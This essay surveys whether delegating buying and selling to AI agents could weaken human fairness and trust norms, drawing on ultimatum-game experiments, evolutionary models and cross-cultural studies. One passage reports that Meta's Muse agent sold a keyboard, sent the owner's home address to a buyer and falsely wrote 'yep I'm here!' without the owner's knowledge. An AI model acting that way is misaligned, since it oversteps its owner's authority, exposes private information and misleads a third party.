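# Delegating Everyday Exchange to AI Agents: Effects on Human Fairness and Trust Norms

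## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. Some of these agents now buy, sell and bargain. Some anthropologists and economists think people learn to deal fairly with strangers partly by trading with them. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) reported that people in societies that depend more on markets divide money more evenly with strangers in experimental games, and that people in larger communities punish unfair divisions more. If trading does help teach fairness, a population that delegates its trading to software may slowly lose some of its fairness and trust. But other influences could sustain these norms, or people could include them in the instructions they give their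 agents. As of late 2026, nobody has followed a population through such a change, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

### One sale, made twice

Suppose Celine is selling a ten-year-old folding bike and asks $75. Rowan replies that the tyres and the latch need work, and offers $55. Celine proposes to split the difference, and they settle on $65.

Those prices come from an actual sale in December 2025 that AI agents negotiated for Celine and Rowan. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market among 69 of the AI company's employees in San Francisco, in which agents running on its Claude models did all the bargaining. Each employee first did an interview of less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. Rowan, for example, asked for an agent that talked like a luckless cowboy, and it did. The agents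 then made deals without going back to their owners for approval, and the employees met only at the end to swap the goods.

Compared with two people haggling, Celine and Rowan no longer did five things:

- They made no offers. Employees could name prices in the interview, but they never had to put a figure to the other person.
- They judged no offers. Rowan did not have to decide whether $75 was too much for a bike with a bad latch.
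- They refused nothing, and so never risked losing a deal over a price that seemed unfair.
- They kept no promise of their own. Participants did bring their goods to the swap, but to honour bargains that software had struck.
- They had no occasion to complain to each other about how the haggling had gone.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the market did not test how strangers deal with each other. It does show that people need to handle little of a sale themselves.

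Splitting the difference is an example of a *fairness norm*, a shared expectation about how to divide gains, which people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Say Celine would have sold the bike for as little as $45 and Rowan would have paid up to $85. Any price in between leaves both better off and divides a gain of $40 between them. At $65, each gets $20. At $55, Rowan gets $30 and Celine gets $10. A norm depends on what people expect of each other, so someone who would divide the gain evenly out of kindness, whatever others did or thought, is being generous rather than following a norm.

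*Reciprocity* means answering good treatment with good and bad treatment with bad, even when this leaves one worse off. *Generalised trust* is a willingness to rely on strangers, as opposed to people one knows. A *sanction* is anything unpleasant that people do to someone for breaking a norm, such as sending a sharp message, leaving a bad rating or walking away from the deal. *Costly punishment* is economists' term for giving up one's own money to reduce the payoff of someone who acted unfairly. It is called *third-party punishment* when the unfair act did not harm the punisher.

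### Delegates, counterparts and platforms

An *AI delegate* makes choices for a person, such as whether to make or accept an offer, and the person receives the gains or losses. The two agents in the bike sale were delegates. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can also be one. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) quoted the company as saying that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for its user.

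An AI counterpart acting for itself has no person behind it. In experiments it is typically a program that plays one side of a game and whose winnings go to nobody. Cheating it hurts no one in any obvious way, whereas cheating a delegate takes money from a person who is out of sight. The messages can look identical in both cases. In Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela told an agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it bid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The agent appeared to be shopping for itself, but the budget was Mikaela's and the seller was a person.

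Much of what researchers know about how people treat machines comes from studies in which the machine itself is the counterpart. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews findings that people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial, and feel less guilt about exploiting it. The *machine penalty* is the drop in cooperation, generosity or trust when people believe they are dealing with a machine rather than a person. Delegated trade raises a separate and more relevant question, which is whether the same penalty falls on a human whom a machine represents.

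A platform matches people and leaves the bargaining to them. Facebook Marketplace, where users in the US and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day (Meta, 2026), began that way. Sellers there answer messages such as "What's the lowest you'll take?", one of several that Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, lists from long experience. Answering these messages is tedious, but it is the practice at issue. The line between platform and delegate has since blurred, because Meta now offers sellers AI replies to buyers' questions. Accepting a price divides the gains from a trade, while confirming that an item is still available does not. eBay draws its line at the purchase. According to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, its user agreement forbids "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review. A buyer under that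 rule still has to judge each deal, though software may have done everything leading up to it.

Delegation can also be one-sided and hidden from the other party. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, recounts that the agent agreed a price with a buyer named Usman, sent him Robb's address and, once he was standing outside, wrote "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the deal. Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. He waited about 20 minutes and complained that the seller had wasted his time. According to 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese report on the sale, he also left Robb a bad rating. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*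 (2026) pointed out that early coverage left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

Usman bargained, trusted a stranger, kept his word and punished a breach, as buyers have always done. Only the seller had delegated his part, and Usman punished him for breaking a promise he did not know he had made. If sellers delegated and buyers did not, buyers would therefore still do much of the work of enforcing norms, but they would sometimes punish sellers who did not know what had been promised.

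### The five games

Real sales are a poor way to study fairness and trust. An observer cannot see the lowest price Celine would have taken, or tell whether Rowan paid $65 out of fairness or to stay on good terms with a colleague. Experimenters therefore use simplified exchanges. In the standard versions of the games below, the players are anonymous to one another, the money is real, and everyone knows the sum at stake.

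In the *dictator game*, one player receives 100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. If the first player gives 20, they keep 80. A player who cares only about money gives nothing.

The *ultimatum game* adds a right of refusal. The proposer offers the responder a share of the 100. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who refuses an offer of 30 gives up 30 to deny the proposer 70, so refusal is a form of costly punishment. Researchers often ask responders in advance which offers they would accept. The lowest of these is the *minimum acceptable offer*, a term that also covers the lowest share a person will leave unpunished in other games.

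In the *trust game*, a sender with 10 can pass any part of it to a receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then returns as much or as little as they like. If the sender passes all 10, the receiver has 30 and can return 15, leaving both with 15, or return nothing, leaving the sender with 0. A sender who doesn't trust the receiver can keep the 10, which leaves the receiver with 0. The keyboard sale was roughly a trust game, with Usman's trip across the city as the amount sent.

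A *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. Four players start with 20 units of money each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each player receives 24 from the pot, and the free rider ends up with 44. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player always earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do. Some versions add a round in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

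The *third-party punishment game* tests whether a bystander will pay to punish unfairness. One player divides 100 with a second, who has no say in the split. A third player holds 50 and can spend 10 of it to take 30 from the divider. If the divider offers 10 and the third player punishes, the three end with 60, 10 and 40. If the third player doesn't punish, they end with 90, 10 and 50. The victim gets 10 either way, and the punisher gains only the satisfaction of punishing.

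### What the games measure

An offer in the ultimatum game can reflect both generosity and fear of rejection. Suppose a proposer dividing 100 cares only about money, thinks there is an even chance that a stranger would refuse 20, and is sure that anyone would accept 40. Offering 20 earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average, while offering 40 earns a certain 60. This proposer therefore offers 40 and looks rather fair. In the dictator game, the same person gives nothing because the recipient can't refuse. Comparing offers in the two games gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear of rejection.

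Fear of rejection is still worth measuring in its own right, because it is a belief that other people will enforce a norm, and norms consist partly of such beliefs. If delegation lowered ultimatum offers but not dictator gifts, the most likely explanation would be that people had come to expect less enforcement but were no less generous.

Choices in the other games also have more than one possible cause. The amount a sender passes in the trust game reflects trust, but also willingness to take risks and perhaps kindness. The amount the receiver returns is better evidence of reciprocity, though a generous receiver would send something back anyway. Contributions in public goods games depend heavily on what each player expects the others to do. Third-party punishment is easier to interpret than most of these choices because the punisher has not been harmed and so isn't taking revenge, but people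 may punish because the experiment gives them the option.

Because no single choice in these games directly reveals a norm, researchers also have to ask players what they expect others to do and approve of. Standard anonymous games leave out much of what keeps real trade stable, including reputation, repeat business, and the awkwardness of meeting someone after breaking a promise.

A responder who states a minimum acceptable offer in advance is acting much like a seller who tells an agent the lowest price to accept. The experimenter follows the responder's instruction exactly, but an AI agent may not follow the seller's.

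### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting these norms to weaken runs like this:

1. Exchange with strangers helps to form norms of fairness, reciprocity and trust.
2. Those norms last only if people keep exercising them in their own dealings. This is the *practice hypothesis*.
3. Delegation to AI agents removes that practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

Comparisons across societies can help test whether exchange shapes norms, but they cannot show which came first, because fair-minded communities may attract more trade. Studies that observe a place as a market arrives, or that randomly assign people to trade, provide better evidence of the order.

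Researchers studying the practice hypothesis can use formal models to work out when an unpractised norm would fade and how fast, given the models' assumptions. Direct evidence would have to come from people who once enforced fairness themselves and then stopped, perhaps because contracts or rating systems took over. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish behaviour that outlasts an encounter from a stable norm, which also needs shared expectations and reinforcement across many interactions. This distinction gives some reason to think that norms depend on continued reinforcement, but it also means that an hour-long laboratory experiment cannot show that a norm has disappeared.

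Whether delegation removes practice depends on how much trading people hand over, what they still decide, and how often they check on the agent. Evidence on this comes from market trials, records of agents at work, and experiments on the instructions people give. Giving instructions may be a kind of practice. One participant in Anthropic's market wanted to come across as nice because the buyers would be coworkers, and another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Both took a position on fairness, though only once, in advance, and without facing the person on the other side.

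The claim that nothing replaces the lost practice is the hardest to establish, because it rules out every other source of practice. People who never haggle still share bills, take turns, work in teams and quarrel with their neighbours. Agents that deal fairly might even show people an example of the norm, as when Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference. Testing the claim requires evidence of how people treat one another after a period of dealing through machines.

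The conclusion needs all four premises. If norms can last without practice, they survive delegation. If instructing an agent exercises them well enough, they shift to how people instruct agents. Neither result would show that delegation is harmless, because bad practice could also erode norms. People who get used to driving hard bargains with machines may start to treat each other the same way. That would be a *spillover*, a change in how people treat other people that persists after they have dealt with or through a machine. Yasseri and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, "norm leakage", and note that the work behind it does not establish how long such effects last or how far they spread. An experiment that found people ruder after bullying a bot would support the worry about spillover, but it would provide little evidence about the practice hypothesis, which concerns people who have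 stopped bargaining altogether.

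## Models of how a norm survives or decays

Responders in the ultimatum game often refuse low offers, even though refusing costs them money. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) note in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* that across many experiments most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent, and about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. If people learn to do what earns them the most money, these refusals should die out, and many fair offers should disappear with them.

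Something must offset what people lose by refusing. Theorists have proposed reputation, punishment shared among many people, imitation, and internalized motives. The practice hypothesis is more plausible under some of these explanations than others, because delegation would disrupt some of these mechanisms and barely affect the rest.

### How fairness can decay unnoticed

Nowak and colleagues begin with a simplified ultimatum game with two possible offers, high and low. Players copy whoever earns more. Some players offer low and accept low. Strict players offer high and refuse low. Lenient players also offer high but would accept a low offer.

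In a population of strict players and a few lenient ones, nobody makes low offers, so the lenient players never get the chance to accept one and earn exactly what the strict players earn. The share of strict players therefore drifts up and down by chance. If the fair offer is 50 out of 100 and the low offer is 20, a low offer earns the proposer 80 from a lenient player and nothing from a strict one, so it beats the fair offer once fewer than 37.5 per cent of players are strict. Sooner or later the share drifts below that point, someone tries a low offer and does well, and others copy it. In this version of the model, any mixture of the three types ends with everyone offering and accepting little.

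The norm starts to decay when people become less willing to refuse unfair offers. Nobody can see this change while offers are still fair, so an economist who tracked only prices would notice nothing until the norm had nearly gone.

### Reputation and shunning

In a fuller version of the model, Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players who could offer and demand any share. A proposer offered either their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted before, whichever was less. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and demands both fell close to zero. As more players heard about each deal, both rose towards an even split. Players who accept a low offer get low offers later, so it helps to be known for refusing them. This holds even if the same two people never meet again, as long as others hear what they accepted.

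Reputation can also make punishment less of a burden on the punisher. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a common project and then spend many rounds helping whichever member is in need. "Shunners" contribute, and afterwards refuse to help anyone who did not. Refusing saves them the resources they would have used to help.

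The threat of shunning works only if the group stays together long enough. In one of the paper's examples, 100 people go through an average of 20 rounds, and each helper gives up 1 unit to provide 2. By the paper's formula, a good name is then worth about 18 units, while contributing takes 5. With five rounds, a good name would be worth about 4.5, and people would do better by free riding. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's history, which is more realistic in a village than in a city. Shunning can sustain a harmful custom as easily as a useful one, because people comply to avoid losing valuable help. *Human cooperation*, a reply in *Nature*, objected that cooperation breaks down if people who defect in the second stage enter the population.

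People also need to know why someone behaved badly. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd compared two ways of judging others when everyone sometimes makes mistakes. Judging people by their acts alone could not sustain cooperation, but taking intent into account could, because it separates people who refuse to help a cheat from people who refuse to help someone deserving. Delegation obscures intent, as it did for the buyer in the keyboard sale. If delegates' deals are also private, fewer people hear who accepted what, and refusing a deal does less for a person's reputation.

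### Many punishers, and copying the majority

In a large society, most people are strangers with unknown histories, so someone has to punish unfair behavior at their own expense. A *second-order free rider* behaves fairly but leaves the punishing to others, and so earns slightly more than those who punish. If people copy those who earn more, punishers become rarer and unfair behavior becomes profitable again.

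Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, asked how large that advantage is. In their model, members of a group decide whether to contribute to a common good and then whether to punish those who didn't. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers only have to punish those who failed by mistake. If a group has 20 members, each fails to contribute by mistake one time in a hundred, and punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 1, then a punisher loses about 0.2 a round. Punishing people who fail to punish lowers the payoff even less, by about 0.04, because two mistakes have to coincide.

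Even a weak tendency to copy common behaviour can outweigh costs this small. Henrich and Boyd assume that people mostly copy the successful but also, to some extent, copy whatever is common. To sustain contributions without punishment, this conformity would have to count for more than half of how people learn. Henrich and Boyd think this is unrealistic, because no new practice could then spread. To sustain punishment, conformity needs a weight roughly equal to the error rate times the cost of punishing, divided by the cost of being punished. If being punished costs three times as much as punishing, the required weight in the group of 20 is about 0.3 per cent. Further rounds, in which people punish those who failed to punish, reduce the required weight even more.

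Punishment is sustainable in this model because breaches are rare. This no longer holds once a group can expect one or more breaches a round, so delegates that routinely made insulting offers would make the norm much harder to enforce. Conformity also protects whatever behavior is already common, and a population in which nobody punishes is stable too. If delegation made refusals rare for long enough, conformity would help keep them rare.

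### Motives that people carry with them

Many people refuse an insulting offer because it makes them angry, and would do so even if nobody found out. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviews how economic life might produce such motives. He compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from those around them, mostly without meaning to. Habits learned at one task can also spread to others. Bowles cites experiments by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on seemingly unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. The experiments show that practice can reshape values, but not that values fade when practice stops.

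An internalised norm might outlast the dealings that produced it, much as an adult who moves abroad usually keeps their accent while their children pick up the local one. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) likewise describes people absorbing norms from parents, other adults and peers. If fairness works this way, adults who stopped bargaining might stay as fair as ever, and any loss would appear in children who never saw them bargain, so a study lasting a few months would miss it.

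Bowles also has a simple model of how motives and money interact, in which two traits compete in a population. Each trait spreads according to how much its holders earn and how common it already is. Fairness can persist even when fair people earn less than unfair people, because people also tend to adopt the common trait. A new institution can upset this balance by changing who meets whom, what people gain from their dealings, or whom they learn from, and delegation could change all three.

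The same theory casts doubt on the idea that trade teaches fairness. Bowles argues that brief, impersonal markets may discourage trustworthiness and generosity, because the parties rarely meet again and learn little about each other. On this account, dealing repeatedly with people one knows sustains good behaviour. Handing the supermarket shop to software would then do little harm to fairness and trust, though handing over a long-standing arrangement with a local supplier might do more.

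### An illustrative example: agents that accept anything

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Proposers who care only about money divide 100 and can offer either 50 or 20. People always accept 50 and reject 20 with probability 0.6. A share *d* of responses then passes to AI delegates that accept any offer, and proposers cannot tell whether a person or a delegate will answer.

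Offering 50 always earns 50. Offering 20 earns 80 if the responder accepts, and the chance of rejection is 0.6(1 − *d*), because only people reject. On average, then, offering 20 earns:

80 × (1 − 0.6(1 − *d*))

With no delegates, that is 32, and the fair offer wins easily. The low offer becomes the better choice once the chance of rejection drops below 0.375, which happens when *d* passes 0.375. (The two figures match by coincidence. If people rejected 20 with probability 0.8, the low offer would start to pay when *d* passed about 0.53.)

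Until delegation reaches the threshold, it does no visible harm. The owners of these undemanding delegates still receive 50, because proposers fear meeting someone who would refuse a lower offer. In effect, the owners are second-order free riders who benefit from other people's refusals. Past the threshold, proposers offer everyone 20. Someone who answers in person rejects that offer six times in ten and averages 8, while the owner of a delegate gets 20. People who copy whoever earns more will then delegate too, which makes low offers even safer for proposers.

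Now let the delegates reject 20 with probability *r*. The chance of rejection becomes 0.6(1 − *d*) + *rd*, and the low offer earns the following:

| Share of responses made by delegates (*d*) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 40 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 48 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 56 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 64 | 50 |

If *r* is 0.2, the low offer earns more than the fair offer once *d* passes about 0.56. If *r* is at least 0.375, the low offer never earns more, even if delegates handle every response. Delegates can therefore reject low offers considerably less often than people do and still keep offers fair, so the outcome depends heavily on how often actual language models reject them.

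The outcome also depends on whether proposers can tell delegates from people. If they could recognise the delegates that accept anything, they would offer them 20 from the start and keep offering people 50. Disclosure would therefore protect people who bargain for themselves, and only those who delegate would receive less.

### Changed incentives and changed norms

Suppose delegates that accept anything handle half of all responses, proposers have switched to offering 20, and a government then bans the delegates. If people still reject 20 with probability 0.6, offering 20 again earns proposers an average of 32. Because only their incentives had changed, proposers return to offering 50 as soon as they notice.

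But suppose that people got used to low offers in the meantime and now reject an offer of 20 with probability 0.3. The low offer then earns proposers 56 on average even without delegates, so they keep making it. The norm itself has changed, and removing the delegates does not change it back. People might relearn the old norm, but only if something else led them to do so.

The two cases look the same while the delegates are present, so low offers in a delegated market are weak evidence about norms. Bowles makes the general point that a changed preference also affects behaviour outside the institution that produced it. Researchers can therefore test for a changed preference by removing the delegates, having people play each other, and measuring what they offer, what they reject and what they expect others to reject.

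*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf. In the model, delegating does not change anyone's preferences, but the share of people with each kind of preference changes over time. A society could therefore become less fair without delegation having made any individual less fair. Researchers would have to follow the same people to tell whether individuals had changed, because comparing the population before and after would not show this.

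Historical cases rarely separate these possibilities. Bowles recounts Florencia Mallon's study of the central highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century, where households owed labour to their community for roads and irrigation. As men left to work in distant mines, many began to send cash instead. Eventually the community could not enforce even the payments, and the practice declined. Paying instead of working may have eroded the norm, but richer peasants had also gained access to distant markets and needed their neighbours less, so changed incentives could account for much of the decline.

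### A model of people and AI agents together

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models an ultimatum game in which some of the players are machines. The population has 100 human proposers, who offer either 50 or 10 out of 100, and 100 human responders, who either insist on 50 or accept anything. AI agents with fixed rules join one side or both. From time to time a person compares their earnings with those of a randomly chosen player on their own side, human or AI, and may adopt that player's strategy. The intensity of selection determines how much earnings affect this choice, ranging from copying almost at random to nearly always copying whoever earns more. The model's output is the proportion of time the population would be fair in the very long run.

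Generous agents, which offer everyone 50, have surprisingly little effect. At best they make human proposers fair, and at the highest intensity they don't do even that. A lenient responder gets 50 from a generous agent, as a strict one does, so strictness brings no advantage and can disappear through drift, as in the model by Nowak and colleagues. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a related model in which a population that adapts to preset agents becomes less cooperative if those agents seem cooperative enough.

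AI responders that always reject offers of 10 work better, because they make low offers fail. One is enough when selection is weak, but about 58 are needed at the highest selection intensity. Discriminating proposers offer 50 to responders who would reject 10, and offer 10 to everyone else. About eight of them are enough even at the highest intensity.

The model's payoffs explain why. With eight discriminating agents and human proposers who all offer 50, strict responders earn 50 on average and lenient ones about 47, a small penalty for leniency but enough to stop the drift. If the human proposers all offer 10 instead, lenient responders earn 10 and strict ones only about 4, because just eight of the 108 proposers make offers they will accept. Strict responders would earn more than lenient ones there only if there were more than 25 discriminating agents. A handful of these agents can therefore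 protect an existing norm, but they could restore a lost one only through a long run of people copying lower-earning strategies. The protective effect is more relevant to a society that already has fairness norms.

Discriminating agents are less dependable under other conditions. When Song and colleagues varied the size of the offers, the number of agents and the intensity of selection, fairness prevailed almost completely in about 50 per cent of settings with discriminating agents, compared with about 88 per cent with generous proposers and strict responders. The comparison is uneven because the trials with generous proposers and strict responders allowed up to 100 agents on each side, while those with discriminating agents allowed them only among proposers. Still, the figure of eight depends on favourable conditions.

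The result also depends on several strong assumptions. One is that discriminating agents know in advance what each responder will accept. If they often misjudged, they would make high offers to some lenient people and low offers to some strict ones. Others are that people copy successful machines as readily as successful people, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone on the other side, and that nobody switches between proposing and responding. In everyday exchange, someone selling a bike this week may be buying a desk the next. The result also depends on there being only two possible offers. With a full range of prices, an agent that offered each person exactly the least they would accept would be a well-informed hard bargainer. People would learn to raise their limits, but those with low limits would get very little while they learned.

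Most importantly, the AI agents in this model are extra players that do not act for anyone. A delegate, by contrast, makes decisions in a person's place, and its gains go to that person, whom others may thank, blame or imitate. The model therefore shows how machines could support a norm among people who still bargain for themselves, but it does not cover people who leave the bargaining to an agent.

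### Four rival predictions

The practice hypothesis predicts that norms weaken. People who have delegated for a long time would accept lower offers from other people, expect fewer refusals and punish less as bystanders, even after they stopped using agents. If the drift mechanism is right, willingness to refuse would fall before offers did. If people mostly absorb norms while growing up, young people would show the effect first.

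Norms could instead move to how people instruct their agents and judge the owners of other agents. People would set limits out of fairness as well as profit, telling an agent not to accept an insulting price or not to squeeze a struggling seller. They would also think less of someone whose agent drove an outrageous bargain, and would complain, leave bad ratings or refuse to deal with that person again. A norm that moved in this way might be weaker than the original, since Yasseri and colleagues observe that people often apply norms of fairness and reciprocity differently to machines. Detailed instructions alone would not show that a norm had moved, because a purely selfish owner would give them too.

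Agents might also maintain the norms, whatever their owners feel. Even without instructions, they would offer fair splits and reject unfair ones often enough to keep low offers unprofitable. Prices would stay fair as delegation spread, but they would shift whenever a developer changed the software. This prediction is compatible with the first one, because fair agents could hide a decline in people's own willingness to refuse unfair offers. The decline would become visible only when people had to bargain for themselves again.

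The remaining possibility is that family, friends and work provide all the practice in fairness that people need. People who delegate nearly all their trade would then treat others as fairly as otherwise similar people who delegate none. Whether this happens depends on whether fairness is a general habit. Breer and Locke's results suggest that lessons from one activity can carry over to others, but Henrich and Boyd point out that norms may belong to particular activities, so that a group cooperates in fishing and house-building but not in war. If fairness in trade is equally specific, heavy delegators would still divide housework evenly but accept poor terms from a stranger selling them a car. Researchers could test this by having the same people play a game presented once as a sale and once as a shared task.

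## Game experiments across societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Most proposers in the game offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, but the Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average. Responders refused only one of 21 offers, though more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent. When Henrich used the same procedure with graduate students at UCLA, they offered 48 per cent on average.

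Until then, economists had found little difference between countries, but nearly all their players had been university students. The Machiguenga result suggested that fairness towards strangers depends on how people live. It led to a series of experiments that are now the best-known evidence for the first premise, that exchange with strangers helps form norms of fairness.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

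*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) gave the first results of a project in 15 small-scale societies, and Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, set out the evidence at length. Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game with foragers, herders and small farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the stake to 58 per cent. Eight of the societies give an idea of the variety:

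| Society | Livelihood | Average offer (% of stake) | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | Forest farming | 25 | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest farming | 26 | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33 | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest farming | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43 | 8 of 30 |
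| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44 | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 48 | 0 of 51 |

No society's members played as if they cared only about money, but responders in several societies came close. Almost half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 per cent or less, and they accepted every one. Aché responders also accepted every offer, but this is weak evidence that they would accept low offers, because they received almost none.

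Among the Au and the Gnau, many proposers offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as they refused low ones. Students almost never behave this way. Henrich and colleagues connect this pattern to gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting even an unrequested gift creates a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support, and people who leave debts unpaid lose standing. Responders may therefore have seen an offer of 60 out of 100 as a bid for status and refused it to avoid the obligation.

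Other groups also seem to have applied rules from their everyday lives to the games. The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, divide each catch into fixed shares for the crew, the sailmaker and others. Their average offer of 58 per cent was the highest in the project. The Orma also played a public goods game, which they immediately named "the harambee game" after *harambee*, the collections that Kenyan villages hold for a school or a road. They put in 58 per cent of their money.

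These offers could reflect both generosity and fear of refusal. Where the data on refusals allowed it, the researchers estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most. Average offers were higher than that in every one of these societies, though in about half the gap was small enough to be chance. Dislike of risk could not plausibly explain the larger gaps. The Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe, would have to dislike risk so much that they would swap a gamble worth $4.50 on average for four cents. But proposers did not know what others would refuse, and many offered just above the highest amount that anyone might have turned down, so caution could still explain much of what they offered. Three of the societies also played the dictator game, which removes the fear of refusal because recipients cannot refuse. Players there gave 60 to 86 per cent as much as they had offered in the ultimatum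 game.

To explain the differences between societies, the field researchers ranked them on several traits, including how much people trade and how much their livelihood depends on cooperating with people outside the immediate family. For each trait, the researchers stood in a line, and each compared the society they knew with those of the people on either side, changing places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues then averaged the trade ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity. This combined score and the cooperation ranking together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

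A score built this way cannot separate the effect of markets from that of living in a large settlement with a chief. It also does not measure differences between individuals, and the results at that level were weak. In six societies, people who worked for wages made offers much like those of their neighbours who did not. The Orma were the only clear exception. Among the Tsimane, people in villages near the market town of San Borja played no more fairly than those in remote ones, although play did vary from village to village.

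If people learned fairness mainly from their own trading, those who traded most should have played differently from their neighbours. The experiments did not find this difference, though some samples were too small to rule it out. The results fit the idea that people learn the norm from their community, whatever they do themselves. If so, one person who handed their shopping to an agent might stay just as fair, because everyone around them would still be bargaining. That reasoning would not apply if a whole town did the same.

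### Who will pay to punish

The first project measured punishment poorly, because responders who received fair offers never had to say which offers they would have refused. In a second round, reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues fixed this by asking 1,762 adults from 15 populations to decide in advance whether to accept each possible offer. They also added the third-party punishment game.

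In every population, more people punished as divisions became less equal, but the level of punishment varied widely. Overall, 56.5 per cent of responders would refuse an offer of 10 per cent of the stake, but the share was below 15 per cent in five populations and above 60 per cent in four. As a result, the most profitable offer for a selfish proposer was 10 per cent of the stake in eight populations and an even split in two.

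Bystanders varied as much in their willingness to punish. About two-thirds of them would give up a tenth of a day's wage to punish a divider who gave nothing. Only about 28 per cent of the Tsimane and the Hadza would do so, compared with more than 90 per cent of the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. In the first project, the Hadza had refused 9 of the 21 lowest offers made to them, so they seem readier to resist unfair treatment of themselves than to pay to punish unfair treatment of others.

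People also refused generous offers well beyond New Guinea. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to refuse as offers rose from half the stake towards all of it. In two of them, half or more of the responders would refuse the entire stake.

Age, sex, education, income, wealth and household size explained little of the difference between populations. But populations that punished more as bystanders also gave more in the dictator game. Where the average minimum acceptable offer was 10 points higher, dictators gave roughly 2 to 3 points more. Dictators can't be punished, so Henrich and colleagues read this as a sign that punishment and generous motives develop together over generations. The result fits that explanation, but the comparison includes only about a dozen populations, and a third factor could raise both punishment and giving.

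### Offers rose with markets, punishment with community size

The 2010 study, which has shaped most later discussion, covered 2,148 people in 15 populations and used three games. It measured *market integration* by the percentage of its calories that a household buys, instead of relying on anthropologists' rankings. Community averages ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri, with 21% on the Fijian island of Yasawa and 43% among the Maragoli.

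The procedure was much more uniform than in the first project. Translators put a fixed script into the local language, and others translated it back to catch mistakes. Players had to work out everyone's earnings correctly in two practice cases in a row before they could take part. The stake was about a day's wage everywhere, or $50 in Missouri and around $2 in many other places. Each player knew that the other player came from the same village, but not who they were.

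Henrich and colleagues found that offers rose with market integration in all three games. Members of communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, income and community size. If the relationship is linear, people in a community that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in one that buys none. Average dictator offers correlated at 0.72 with integration, so integration alone statistically accounts for about half of the variation between populations. Belonging to a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, was also associated with higher offers, though not in every game.

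Community size predicted how much people punished but not how much they offered, a distinction that summaries of the study often blur. By the study's estimates, the odds that a responder in the ultimatum game would demand a higher minimum offer rose by a factor of about 2.4 with each additional 1,000 people in the community.

Market integration went with less punishment in that game. Among communities of the same size, 20 points more integration went with about 40 per cent lower odds of a higher minimum. One sentence in the study's supplement states the opposite, but the supplement's tables and summary agree on the direction. Without the adjustment for community size, integration had no clear relationship with refusals. That would happen if larger communities also tended to buy more of their food, because the two influences would roughly cancel out. In the third-party game, the negative effect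 was less reliable and disappeared under one of the two measures of community size.

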